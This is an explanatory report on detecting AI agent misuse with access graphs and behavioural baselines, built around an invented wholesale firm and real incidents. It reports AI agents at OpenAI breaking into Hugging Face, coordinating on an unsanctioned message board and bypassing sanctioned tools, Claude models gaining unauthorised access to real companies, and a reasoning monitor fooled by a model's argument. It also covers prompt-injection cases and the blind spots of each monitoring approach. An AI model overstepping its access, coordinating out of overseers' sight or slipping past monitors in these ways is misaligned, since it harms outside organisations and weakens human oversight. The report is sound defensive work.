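# Monitoring AI agents' tool and resource access with access graphs and behavioural baselines

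## Background: access graphs, baselines and AI agents

An access graph is a map of who uses what inside an organisation. It links people, machines and programs to the databases, files and services they use. Security teams use these graphs to learn what access is usual for each account, and they investigate departures from it. They developed the practice for employees and servers, but companies now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which piece of software to use next. These agents log in, query databases and send email much as employees do. It is difficult to tell from an agent's pattern of access whether it has started to use a tool or credential in a harmful way, because unusual access is often harmless and harmful access sometimes looks usual.

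### Why security teams profile behaviour

An access rule specifies which resources an account may open, regardless of who is using the account. An intruder with a clerk's password can therefore open everything the clerk can without breaking a rule, and the log entries appear under the clerk's name. Only a change in behaviour reveals the intruder, such as when an account normally used to read invoices during office hours is used at night to copy the customer list.

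The idea of looking for such differences goes back to 1980. According to the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective*, James P. Anderson wrote that year in a report for a classified customer that audit records (the logs of who did what on a computer) could expose misuse. Dorothy Denning's 1986 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* is widely regarded as the founding work of the field. It proposed keeping a historical profile of each user, matching every new audit record against the profile, updating the profile when necessary, and reporting whatever does not fit. This scheme is still recognisable in current products. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Jackson, Stallings and colleagues built an early system of this sort, NADIR, which summarised the activity of each user and of the whole network in weekly profiles and compared them with expert-written rules about suspicious and normal activity.

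The practice is now called user and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA. According to IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, the analyst firm Gartner coined the term in 2015 for software that profiles servers, routers and other devices as well as people. A UEBA product takes in logs from login systems, email servers and network traffic and fits statistical models to them. IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics* lists typical login hours, locations, data volumes and applications among the quantities modelled. Gartner's *Market Guide for UEBA* (2018) advised buyers to allow at least 30 days for a trial, so that the software could learn what was normal in their own organisation.

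Stolen passwords are a less common way into systems than they used to be. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which draws on data from 2025, reports that 31% of breaches began with software flaws, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years. Credentials were the entry point in 13%, according to TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026), which covers the same study. Passwork, a vendor with an interest in the matter, cites the study's broader finding that attackers abused credentials at some stage of 39% of breaches. Behaviour analytics is a tool for the stages after entry, when the intruder is already inside and using someone else's identity.

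### The access graph

Take an invented wholesale company, Tarnfield. Every name and number attached to it is invented too. Three of its employees use four of its systems:

- Ana, an accounts clerk, uses mail and the invoice database.
- Ben, also an accounts clerk, uses mail, the invoice database and the payroll system.
- Chloe, a developer, uses mail and the code repository.

If each person and each system is a dot, or node, and a line, or edge, joins each person to every system they have used, the result is an access graph with seven nodes and seven edges. In general, the nodes are actors (people, machines, agents) and resources, and an edge can have a number attached, such as how often the actor used the resource that week. The graph gains an edge when an actor uses a resource for the first time on record.

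Tarnfield's graph is bipartite, which means it has two kinds of node, here actors and resources, and every edge connects one kind to the other. No edge connects two actors, such as Ana and Ben, or two resources, such as the payroll system and mail.

An egonet is one node together with its direct neighbours and all the edges among them. Ana's egonet consists of Ana, mail, the invoice database and two edges. It is a star, as is every egonet in a bipartite graph, because a node's neighbours are all of one kind and have no edges to each other. This makes egonets less informative than in a graph of phone calls, where some of a person's contacts also call one another and the number who do is a useful clue about that person. In an access graph, an actor's egonet shows only how many resources the actor uses, which ones they are and how heavily the actor uses each.

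*Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (Akoglu, Tong and Koutra, 2014) gives several reasons to use a graph rather than a list of each person's logins, and two of them matter most here. First, whether an item is odd depends on what surrounds it. Ben's use of payroll, for example, means little until one knows that the other accounts clerk never opens it. Second, a fraudster can easily fake a login time or location but usually cannot see the whole network, and so cannot easily blend into it. This second argument is weaker against an insider, who may know well which colleagues use what.

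### Two comparisons: an actor's own past and its peers

A baseline is a model of what is usual, and a deviation score is a number for how far observed access lies from it. The simplest useful score counts standard deviations. If an actor's weekly use of a resource has averaged $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then a week with $x$ uses has the score

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose Ana has looked up an average of 200 invoices a week, with a standard deviation of 20. A week with 300 lookups scores (300 − 200)/20 = 5, which is far outside her normal range.

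"Usual" has two meanings, which product descriptions tend not to separate. Gartner's definition, for example, speaks of profiles "across time and peer group horizons". An own-history baseline is a model of what one actor usually does, learned from that actor's past. A peer baseline is a model of what is usual among comparable actors over the same period. The score of 5 above comes from Ana's own history. If it was the last week of the quarter and Ben, her only peer, made 290 lookups, Ana would look ordinary compared with him.

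The two baselines can also disagree the other way round. Ben has opened the payroll system every month for years, so this is normal by his own history, but no other accounts clerk does it. He may be covering for an absent colleague, or somebody may have forgotten to withdraw an old permission. An own-history baseline cannot detect misuse that was already under way while the model was learning, because the model learned it as normal behaviour. A peer baseline misses problems that affect all the peers at once, because none of them stands out.

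Elastic's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?*, a vendor's account, notes that peer comparison produces fewer alarms when everybody's work changes together, and that it can be used to judge accounts too new to have a history. An actor with no true peers can only be compared with its own history, which works as long as its job stays roughly the same. OddBall, a well-known method for scoring egonets, is a form of peer comparison, since it compares each node's egonet with those of the other nodes in the graph.

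### AI agents and their tools

Six national cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They say an agent relies on an AI model to interpret a situation, make decisions and act, and works with external tools, data sources, memory and some form of planning. People set the agent's goals and permissions, and it then runs without continuous human intervention.

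Tarnfield's invoicing agent reads suppliers' invoices as they arrive by email, checks each against the invoice database and enters it for payment. The agent makes a tool call each time it uses an outside function, such as one that searches the database or sends a message. A session is one run of the agent on one task, including all its tool calls.

Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 to replace the separate connections developers had to build for each data source (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). By May 2026 it had become the de facto standard, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In July 2026 the MCP project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer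 kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Under the protocol, the agent's software, called the client, asks a tool server for its list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The language model picks a tool, and the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. The server runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls this design "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke tools on its own, although the specification also recommends that a human be able to refuse a call. For monitoring, the main difference from older software is that a conventional invoicing program makes the calls its programmers specified, while an agent may make a different sequence of calls to the same tools for two similar invoices.

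A tool call has metadata (which tool, when, how much) and content (the text of the arguments and response). An access graph needs only the metadata. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes it easier to collect, because requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, according to the project's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a company that wants to know which calls belonged to one task must track this by other means.

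### Whose credentials an agent uses

The agent identity is the account or credential under which an agent's access is logged. It often belongs to a person. Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization* (2025) provides for clients that make requests "on behalf of resource owners", and the NSA gives the example of a GitHub tool server user who grants blanket access, which lets the tools read and write across that user's public and private code repositories. An agent can also have its own account, for which MCP offers an extension for machine-to-machine login. Authorization is optional in MCP, however, and the NSA found that many implementations leave out authentication entirely, so they check no identity. The protocol calls for each client to give its name and version with every request, but the client supplies these itself, so they don't prove its identity.

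The choice of account determines whether an agent appears as a separate actor in the access graph. If Tarnfield's invoicing agent works under Ana's account, its edges attach to Ana's node, and her baseline mixes her activity with the agent's. With its own account, the agent is a fourth actor, with edges to mail and the invoice database. The six agencies recommend that developers give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. Without something similar, there is no separate baseline for the agent.

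An attacker can misuse an AI agent's valid identity much as they would a stolen password. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on, inherits the agent's broad permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent identity performed every action. Among many other measures, the guidance recommends anomaly detection with rules or behavioural baselines. It also warns that detection models tuned to normal behaviour can miss an impersonator until a clear anomaly appears. The guidance's scenarios are hypothetical, and it does not measure how well baselines work on agents.

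An AI agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. An access graph with a single node for the whole booking system would have shown only that the assistant used the system, as its user had asked.

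Office workers' habits are also a poor guide to how agents behave. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam argues that activity at three in the morning is not suspicious for an agent, and that an agent may legitimately contact dozens of services within seconds. Whitelaw concludes that each agent needs its own baseline, which may change at any point. Exabeam sells behaviour analytics, so this conclusion suits its business, but the point about working hours is hard to dispute. The possibility of change is a harder problem, because a baseline becomes less useful as an agent's work departs from the work used to build it.

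### Four measures of a detector

A detector flags a session when its deviation score exceeds a threshold. Suppose Tarnfield's invoicing agent runs 10,010 sessions in a year, and that investigators later establish that ten of them were bad. These counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 108 | 9,902 | 10,010 |

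Recall is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags (100 of 10,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad (8 of 108, or about 7%).

A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate can still produce thirteen false alarms in every fourteen when bad sessions are rare. In a laboratory test with 1,000 bad sessions and 10,000 harmless ones, the same detector flags 800 of the bad and 100 of the harmless, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 89%. A precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of bad sessions in the data.

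Recall and the false positive rate both depend on where the team sets the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad session above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two bad sessions score 9 and 4 and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1, there are six pairs of one bad and one harmless session. The bad session scores higher in every pair except 4 and 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

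Researchers like AUROC because it lets them compare detectors without having to agree on a threshold. A security team should treat it with some caution because it covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all harmless work. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how many bad sessions they catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

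## Deciding what the monitor must catch

Suppose that in eight of Tarnfield's ten bad sessions the invoicing agent opened a system it had never used before, and in the other two it paid an invoice into the wrong bank account. A detector that flags only first-time access catches the first eight, which gives it a recall of 80%, but it will miss every wrong payment. So before a company builds or buys a detector, it has to decide which kinds of misuse it wants to catch.

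### Five kinds of misuse

One way to sort misuse is by cause. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, which describes a monitoring service for AI agents, uses categories such as tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and "rogue agents" that abandon their assigned role. Sorting by cause is useful to an investigator who can read the agent's prompts and responses, which the service requires customers to record.

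An access graph holds only metadata, and the same cause can leave quite different traces in it. In prompt injection, for example, someone plants text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction. The text may lead the agent to open a database it has never used, or to enter one wrong number in a form it fills in every day.

For an access graph, it is more useful to classify misuse by whether it adds a new edge, changes the volume on an existing edge, or does neither. The examples here are invented.

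| Kind of misuse | Example at Tarnfield | New edge? | Change in volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential: somebody else uses the agent's login | A thief copies the invoice database | Only if the thief opens something the agent never uses | Yes, if the thief copies in bulk |
| Overreach: the agent goes outside its task on its own | The agent can't find a supplier's address and looks in the payroll system | Yes, unless it already uses that system for other work | Sometimes, if it tries many things |
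| Injection into a new tool | Text in an invoice sends the agent to the code repository | Yes | Little or none |
| Injection within usual tools | Text in an invoice makes the agent enter a different bank account | No | Usually none |
| Hand-off: another agent carries out the task | The invoicing agent asks a reporting agent to look up salaries | None for the invoicing agent | Perhaps a small rise for the reporting agent |

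Overreach and an injection that leads the agent to a new tool both appear in the graph as the agent's first use of a resource. An investigator has to read the session to learn whether planted text was involved. This is tolerable because someone should read the session in either case.

The worst case for this method is an injection that uses only the agent's usual tools. The invoicing agent searches the database, enters the invoice and sends a confirmation, as it does for every other invoice, and only the account number differs. A record of which tools the agent uses, and how often, will not show this difference. Experiments are needed to test whether a detector that also reads the tools' arguments does better. An agent can do similar harm without injected text, as the gym-booking assistant did when it removed a stranger from a waiting list.

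Hand-offs are awkward for a different reason. A bipartite graph has no edges between actors, so it can't record that one agent asked another for something. The salary lookup appears under the reporting agent, which may look up salaries every day. If it has never done so before, the graph gains a new edge, but the edge is attached to the reporting agent rather than the agent that made the request.

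Whatever the kind of misuse, somebody who knows what is normal for an account can try to stay within it.

### The Drift thefts: a stolen credential

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Each connection relied on an access token, a string of characters that lets one program log in to another without a password. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, said in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* that an intruder got into its GitHub account between March and June 2025 and then obtained Drift customers' tokens.

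Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the Salesforce thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. They also found that the intruder used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Google estimated that the campaign may have hit more than 700 companies, according to The Record.

One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline precise to the second. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with Drift's credential at 22:14 on 12 August and immediately requested a list of every type of record. The next evening the intruder began taking data from customer support cases, and on 14 August spent hours counting records and studying how the support team worked. After a pause of nearly 48 hours, the intruder returned on 16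 August to count the support cases, then logged in from a new network address on 17 August and exported their text in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of the cases, and Cloudflare later found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text.

Cloudflare learned of this on 23 August, eleven days after the first login and six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about unusual Drift-related activity. Salesloft had also been slow to detect the problem. In a 20 August notice quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), it said it had detected a security issue "today", twelve days after the thefts began. It asked customers to renew the connection but did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens.

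This theft adds no edge to the simplest access graph, because the thief used the connection that Drift's account already had to Salesforce. A new edge can appear only in a finer graph, where each type of Salesforce record is a separate node. In that graph, the thief's requests for user lists and for the history of support teams might count as first uses. Cloudflare has not published which records Drift normally read, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they were, or calculate a deviation score for the large export.

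The logs also contained clues that a plain graph of actors and resources leaves out. Cloudflare lists two network addresses and five client program names as signs of the intruder. These may well be better evidence of a stolen credential than the graph, since a thief will usually use a different machine and different software from the agent's.

An alert on the first evening's listing would have come about 21 hours before the first theft of case data and four and a half days before the main export. A detector that waited for a jump in volume would have had three minutes to act, and one that scores activity once a day would have reported the loss afterwards. Cloudflare now recommends watching for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar places, though it says logs of traffic between outside services can be hard to capture. Larsen and colleagues advise victims to check the Drift connection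 user for unusual activity, which is possible only because Drift had its own user.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: overreach and a hand-off

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without being told to. They were taking a test of hacking skill with some safeguards switched off, and were looking for the answers. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

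Inside OpenAI, the agents got software packages from an internal server, and many of them shared one login to it until early July. From 12 May they also used the server to leave notes for each other. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the server for the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents went from users' credentials to Hugging Face's own production credentials, ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

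The same event therefore belongs to two kinds. In OpenAI's logs it is overreach by the company's own agents, and in Hugging Face's logs it is the use of stolen credentials, in which known accounts began to do unfamiliar things.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the discovery to "earlier this week", so at most five days after agents first reached its production systems. The company uses a language model to sort the signals from its anomaly detection, and several signals taken together revealed the intrusion. The disclosure does not name these signals, but it does say that the more than 17,000 recorded events came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). An own-history baseline works poorly for such sandboxes because they disappear before they build up much history, and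 only the accounts they use last long enough to have one.

OpenAI received three alerts of its own, and OpenAI describes what became of each:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a sweep of network ports. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.
- On 5 July an alert followed the crash of the package server, which had failed under heavy agent traffic. This time responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.
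- On 19 July the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls from roles that belonged to the package server. A day later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced.

None of the three alerts was about traffic to Hugging Face. The last came eight days after the break-in there began, and it was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems.

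An access graph could have recorded the activity behind each alert. The port sweep would appear as a burst of attempted new edges, provided that the graph included failed attempts. The crash came from high volume on an existing edge, and the identity calls look like an account doing something it had not done before. It is unclear from the report whether the tool judged those calls "unusual" against a learned profile or a fixed rule. (The "common monitoring baseline" that OpenAI plans is a minimum level of monitoring across all research systems, not a profile of normal behaviour.) Staff also had usable signals well before 19 July. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, and the June responders saw the board too, so the delay was due as much to how staff interpreted the signals as to missing signals.

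The message board is the hardest part for an access graph to catch. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes it as a shared, unsanctioned board on which the agents coordinated a hack over several days. One agent found a credential and passed it through the board to an agent in a separate test run, which used it. The agents reached the board through the package server, which they had permission to use. While they shared a login, a graph built from logins would have merged them into one node with one ordinary edge. OpenAI removed that login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the board used in the Hugging Face break-in appeared, but separate logins would only have given each agent its own ordinary edge. An agent fetching a package would still have looked like one leaving stolen credentials for the next, apart from how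 much they read and wrote.

Agents can also hand over work openly. OpenAI trains its models to pass tasks to one another through an official collaboration tool, and a company can log each request that goes through such a tool. But the agents in July bypassed it. They also created accounts, including 22 administrator accounts that responders removed on 20 July. A new account has no past behaviour to compare against, so the monitor needs a separate alert for new accounts.

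### Anthropic's test runs: overreach that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

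In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 used a security company's leaked credentials to get into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

No alert went off in any of these cases. Anthropic found the runs on 23 and 24 July by going through transcripts, about three months after the earliest run in April. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The company concedes that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

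Overreach of this sort should be easy to catch. A machine that should have no internet access should have no edges to outside addresses, so a team can flag the first such edge without a learned baseline. Overreach is harder to catch when an agent has good reasons for outside access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. In a graph with a single node for "the internet", those actions would have followed an expected edge.

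A later assessment by Anthropic shows roughly how many harmless sessions a rule about outside addresses can flag. The first search had missed a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026, so the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

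Those four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. A detector for new edges in the access graph should do better, because Anthropic deliberately used broad criteria for flagging, and an address can appear in a transcript without the agent connecting to it. Even so, an unfamiliar address is weak evidence by itself.

Metadata has the advantage that a connection to a real company's server looks the same in a network log whatever the model's reasoning. This seems a good reason to keep an access monitor alongside one that reads reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also misled the monitor. By contrast, OpenAI says its own reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.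 Both companies ran these tests themselves, after the fact.

In both companies' cases, overreach often began when an agent got stuck. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. A run of failed calls might therefore be an early warning, though neither company has published how often such runs end harmlessly.

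Unlike an invoicing agent, all these agents were working on hacking tasks without their usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that attempts to compromise outside infrastructure could drop to less than 1% of their earlier rate when the agents ran with its production software and instructions. The incidents are good evidence of what overreach looks like in the logs, but not of how often a company like Tarnfield should expect it.

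### Choosing for Tarnfield

Nobody has published baselines for these cases, such as how many Salesforce records Drift read on an ordinary day or how much OpenAI's agents normally wrote to the package server. The accounts show that a trace existed, but without those figures we can't tell how far it stood out, or how many harmless sessions would have been flagged by a threshold that caught it. None of the cases involves prompt injection, so they can't show whether a monitor would catch either form of it.

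They are still enough for Tarnfield to decide what the monitor must catch. The monitor should flag the invoicing agent's first use of any system and its failed attempts. The agent needs only mail and the invoice database, so these alerts should be rare. The monitor should also check volume every few minutes, since a nightly check would have missed the Drift export while it was happening. If Tarnfield adds a second agent, it should give that agent its own login and log every request between the two, including which agent made it.

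Tarnfield shouldn't expect an access graph to catch the remaining case, the altered bank account. Before the agent pays into any changed account, Ana can phone the supplier on a number the company already has.

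## Building the access graph from an agent's logs

On an ordinary day Tarnfield's invoicing agent handles six invoices and makes 72 tool calls, 60 to the invoice database and 12 to mail. Listing the database's tables separately gives six resources:

| Resource | What the agent does there | Calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice table | Searches for duplicates and related invoices | 40 |
| Mailbox | Reads six invoices and sends six confirmations | 12 |
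| Supplier table | Looks up names and bank accounts | 8 |
| Payment table | Enters each invoice for payment | 6 |
| Purchase-order table | Checks the order, if there was one | 4 |
| Tax-code table | Looks up unusual rates | 2 |

These figures are invented, and they describe a quieter agent than the one with 10,010 sessions a year that illustrated precision. Three invented test days go with them:

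- The ordinary day has the 72 calls in the table.
- The bulk day has 828 more calls to the invoice table, which makes 868 there and 900 in all.
- The payroll day has the usual 72 calls and one read of the payroll database, which the agent has never touched before.

On the bulk day, a thief might have been copying invoices, or Ana might have asked the agent to look for duplicates before an audit. A graph can't show which of these happened, but it should at least show that the day was different. It is easy to build a graph in which the bulk day or the payroll day looks ordinary.

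### Which log to use

An identity provider checks an account's credentials at login. Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, marks log entries that involve agents and distinguishes an agent's template, a running instance of it, and a user account made for it. This makes its logs a good source for a list of actors. However, agents' sign-ins can appear in any of four sign-in logs, so a team that reads only one may miss some. A login is also weak evidence of use, because an agent that has logged in can read one invoice or 868. The day of the bulk read would therefore look ordinary in these logs.

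A tool gateway sits between agents and tool servers and passes on each call, so its log can have an entry for every call except those that bypass the gateway. The contents of an entry vary by product. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events* shows example entries from July 2025 that include the tool's name but redact the arguments and results. One records a successful call to a tool that lists tables, without showing which tables it listed. The caller's account appears as "anonymous", so the company has to identify the agent, mainly by matching an identifier from the access token. The example entry for a rejected token lacks this identifier and has only a network address and the client software's description of itself, which makes it hard to count an agent's failed attempts. Boomi's *MCP Gateway audit logs*, by contrast, include the tool, the server and the arguments.

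OpenTelemetry is a standard format for recording what software does as it runs. Its traces link the records of operations that belong to one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for identifiers for the agent and its conversation, the agent's name and version, and the type of operation, such as running a tool. MCP no longer has sessions, but the conversation identifier can show which calls belonged to one task. A trace can also follow a call from the agent to the tool server. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), which documents a software package for doing this, describes how the MCP request carries the trace's identifier so that the records from both sides can be linked.

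Many of these fields are required only when the information is available, and the conventions still have "development" status. A trace also exists only if somebody has set up the agent's software to record one, so monitoring can have gaps. For example, Google Cloud's anomaly detection service, which reads OpenTelemetry data, doesn't list agents that run outside Google's agent runtime or have tracing switched off.

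None of these logs reliably shows what a program does after a tool call starts it. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) instead used the operating system to record the programs agents started, the files they opened and the hosts they contacted. In one run, the agent's own log contained a single action, a piece of code that looked up seven paper titles, while the operating system recorded 35 connections to the lookup service. They also describe a malicious add-on with a script that finishes normally according to the agent's log, while the system log shows it opening a private key and connecting to an outside server.

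This matters most for agents that can run code. Tarnfield's agent can't, so a gateway log that includes the arguments of each call should be enough to build the graph's edges, and OpenTelemetry's conversation identifier can be used to group the calls by invoice.

### Who counts as the actor

A tool call could be attributed to the language model, the deployed agent built on it, one running copy of that agent, or the user who asked for the work. The choice determines which history the monitor compares the call with.

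The model is usually a poor choice for the node that represents an agent in the graph. If Tarnfield's invoicing and reporting agents run on the same model, the graph merges them, and the reporting agent's salary lookups make payroll access look normal for both. A single running copy is often too narrow because it may disappear before it has any history, as the sandboxes in the Hugging Face break-in did. The best default is the deployed agent, which groups all its running copies under one node. Microsoft's logs allow this because several running instances can share one template, and each log entry can carry the template's identifier. The team should still record which copy made each call, or one copy's odd behaviour may go unnoticed among fifty normal copies.

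When an agent works for several people, the access graph should show which user each call was for. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), logs often don't distinguish calls an agent makes for a user from calls the user makes directly. As a remedy, the paper describes an access token that identifies both the person who gave the authority and the agent that acted. With these tokens, Tarnfield can keep the agent as the node and attach the user's name to each edge.

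A shared account can hide both of the unusual days. Suppose the invoicing agent's calls to the invoice table have a standard deviation of 4 around their average of 40. The 828 extra calls are then 207 standard deviations above normal. Now suppose a reporting program uses the same account and makes 5,000 calls a day to that table, with a standard deviation of 400. If the two vary independently, their combined standard deviation is

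$$\sqrt{400^2 + 4^2} \approx 400$$

and the same 828 calls are only about 2 standard deviations above normal. A busy day for the reporting program would look much the same. The payroll read disappears even more easily. If the agent works under Ben's account, the edge to payroll is already there, because Ben uses payroll himself.

Such accounts are common. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under human users' identities, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% couldn't clearly tell agent activity from human activity. According to SecurityBrief UK, the survey had 228 responses, and Aembit, an identity and access management company, paid for it and helped write the questions.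 The exact percentages may therefore be unreliable, but the problem is probably not rare.

Giving each agent its own identity, as the six agencies advise, would avoid this mixing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends linking each agent's identifier to a named owner. Investigators would then know whom to ask about a day of unusual activity.

### How fine a resource is

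A resource can be a whole server, a tool, a table or a single file. If each resource is a server, the invoicing agent has two edges, one to the invoice database and one to mail. The payroll read would then show up as a new edge, provided payroll has its own server, but the graph would not show the agent opening a table of directors' expenses inside the invoice database.

Tools are an obvious unit because the gateway logs their names, but a tool's name may reveal little about what the agent reached. If Tarnfield has one general database query tool that can reach both invoices and payroll, the day the agent queries payroll adds no edge to the graph. To detect that change, the team needs the table's name from the tool call's arguments or the database's log. OpenTelemetry has a field for a resource's address, and its two examples are a database address that includes "customers" and the path of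 a single PDF file.

Individual files are usually too fine-grained to use as nodes. Each invoice arrives as a new PDF, so a graph with a node for every file would gain six new edges on an ordinary day. Websites can cause the same problem. Bühler and colleagues ran one agent three times on the same task, checking a bibliography for invented references, and it passed all nine tests each time. In the third run, its first searches didn't find enough, and it contacted three websites it hadn't used in the other runs. A rule that flagged every new host would have flagged that run even though it was harmless.

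For Tarnfield, it seems about right to treat each table, mailbox and folder of invoices as one resource. A useful check is to count the new edges that appear during a few weeks of harmless work. If several appear every day, the resources are probably defined too finely.

### Edge weights and time windows

The simplest weight is 1 if the agent used a resource and 0 if it did not. This shows the payroll day but not the bulk day, since the agent used the invoice table on both the bulk day and the ordinary day. Raw counts show both. Shares of the total are tempting because they allow for busy and quiet days, and Bühler and colleagues use them to compare runs. If resource $i$ takes a share $u_i$ of one run's activity and a share $v_i$ of the other's, the similarity of the two runs is the sum of the smaller shares divided by the sum of the larger ones:

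$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i \min(u_i, v_i)}{\sum_i \max(u_i, v_i)}$$

A similarity of 1 means the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 means no resources in common. They calculate similarity separately for commands, files and hosts, then average the three.

For Tarnfield's resources, the formula gives the bulk day a similarity of 0.42 to the ordinary day, because the invoice table's share jumps from 56% to 96%. The payroll day gets 72/74, or 0.97, so it looks almost perfectly normal. A day with ten times the usual calls to every resource would get 1. Shares suit Bühler and colleagues, who want to see whether an agent solves a task consistently, but a security team should store the raw counts and calculate shares from them when needed. It should also store the size of each response, because a thief might need only one call to copy a whole table.

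Counts need a time window. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) uses ten-second windows for agents that control smart homes, where an unlocked door is urgent. Short windows allow earlier alarms but contain few calls. The original test runs in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) had only three to five calls each, too few to model behaviour, so the researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. Their detector starts scoring at the twentieth event, so it was active for 61% of events in these sessions, compared with 10% in sessions of about 20 calls. Tarnfield's agent makes about 12 calls per invoice, so a similar detector would never start scoring if it treated each invoice as a session. If it treated each day as a session, it could score about three quarters of the calls.

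Tarnfield can use several time windows. It can count calls every five minutes to catch a fast export, add them up by day for the baseline, and keep a much longer record of which edges exist. The longer record needs an expiry rule, because otherwise an edge from a single mistake two years ago would count as familiar forever. But if edges expired after 30 days, a tax report that the agent prepares every quarter would look new each time.

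### Links between agents

When the invoicing agent asks the reporting agent for a salary, ordinary logs show only the reporting agent's lookup, not the request that prompted it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the share of actions for which a company can recover the whole chain of responsibility. If Tarnfield could trace 15 of 20 salary lookups back to the original request, its score would be 75%.

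Few companies would probably do well on this measure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey, separate from the one Aembit funded, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Even if each agent in the chain has a valid identity, the link to the person's request can be lost.

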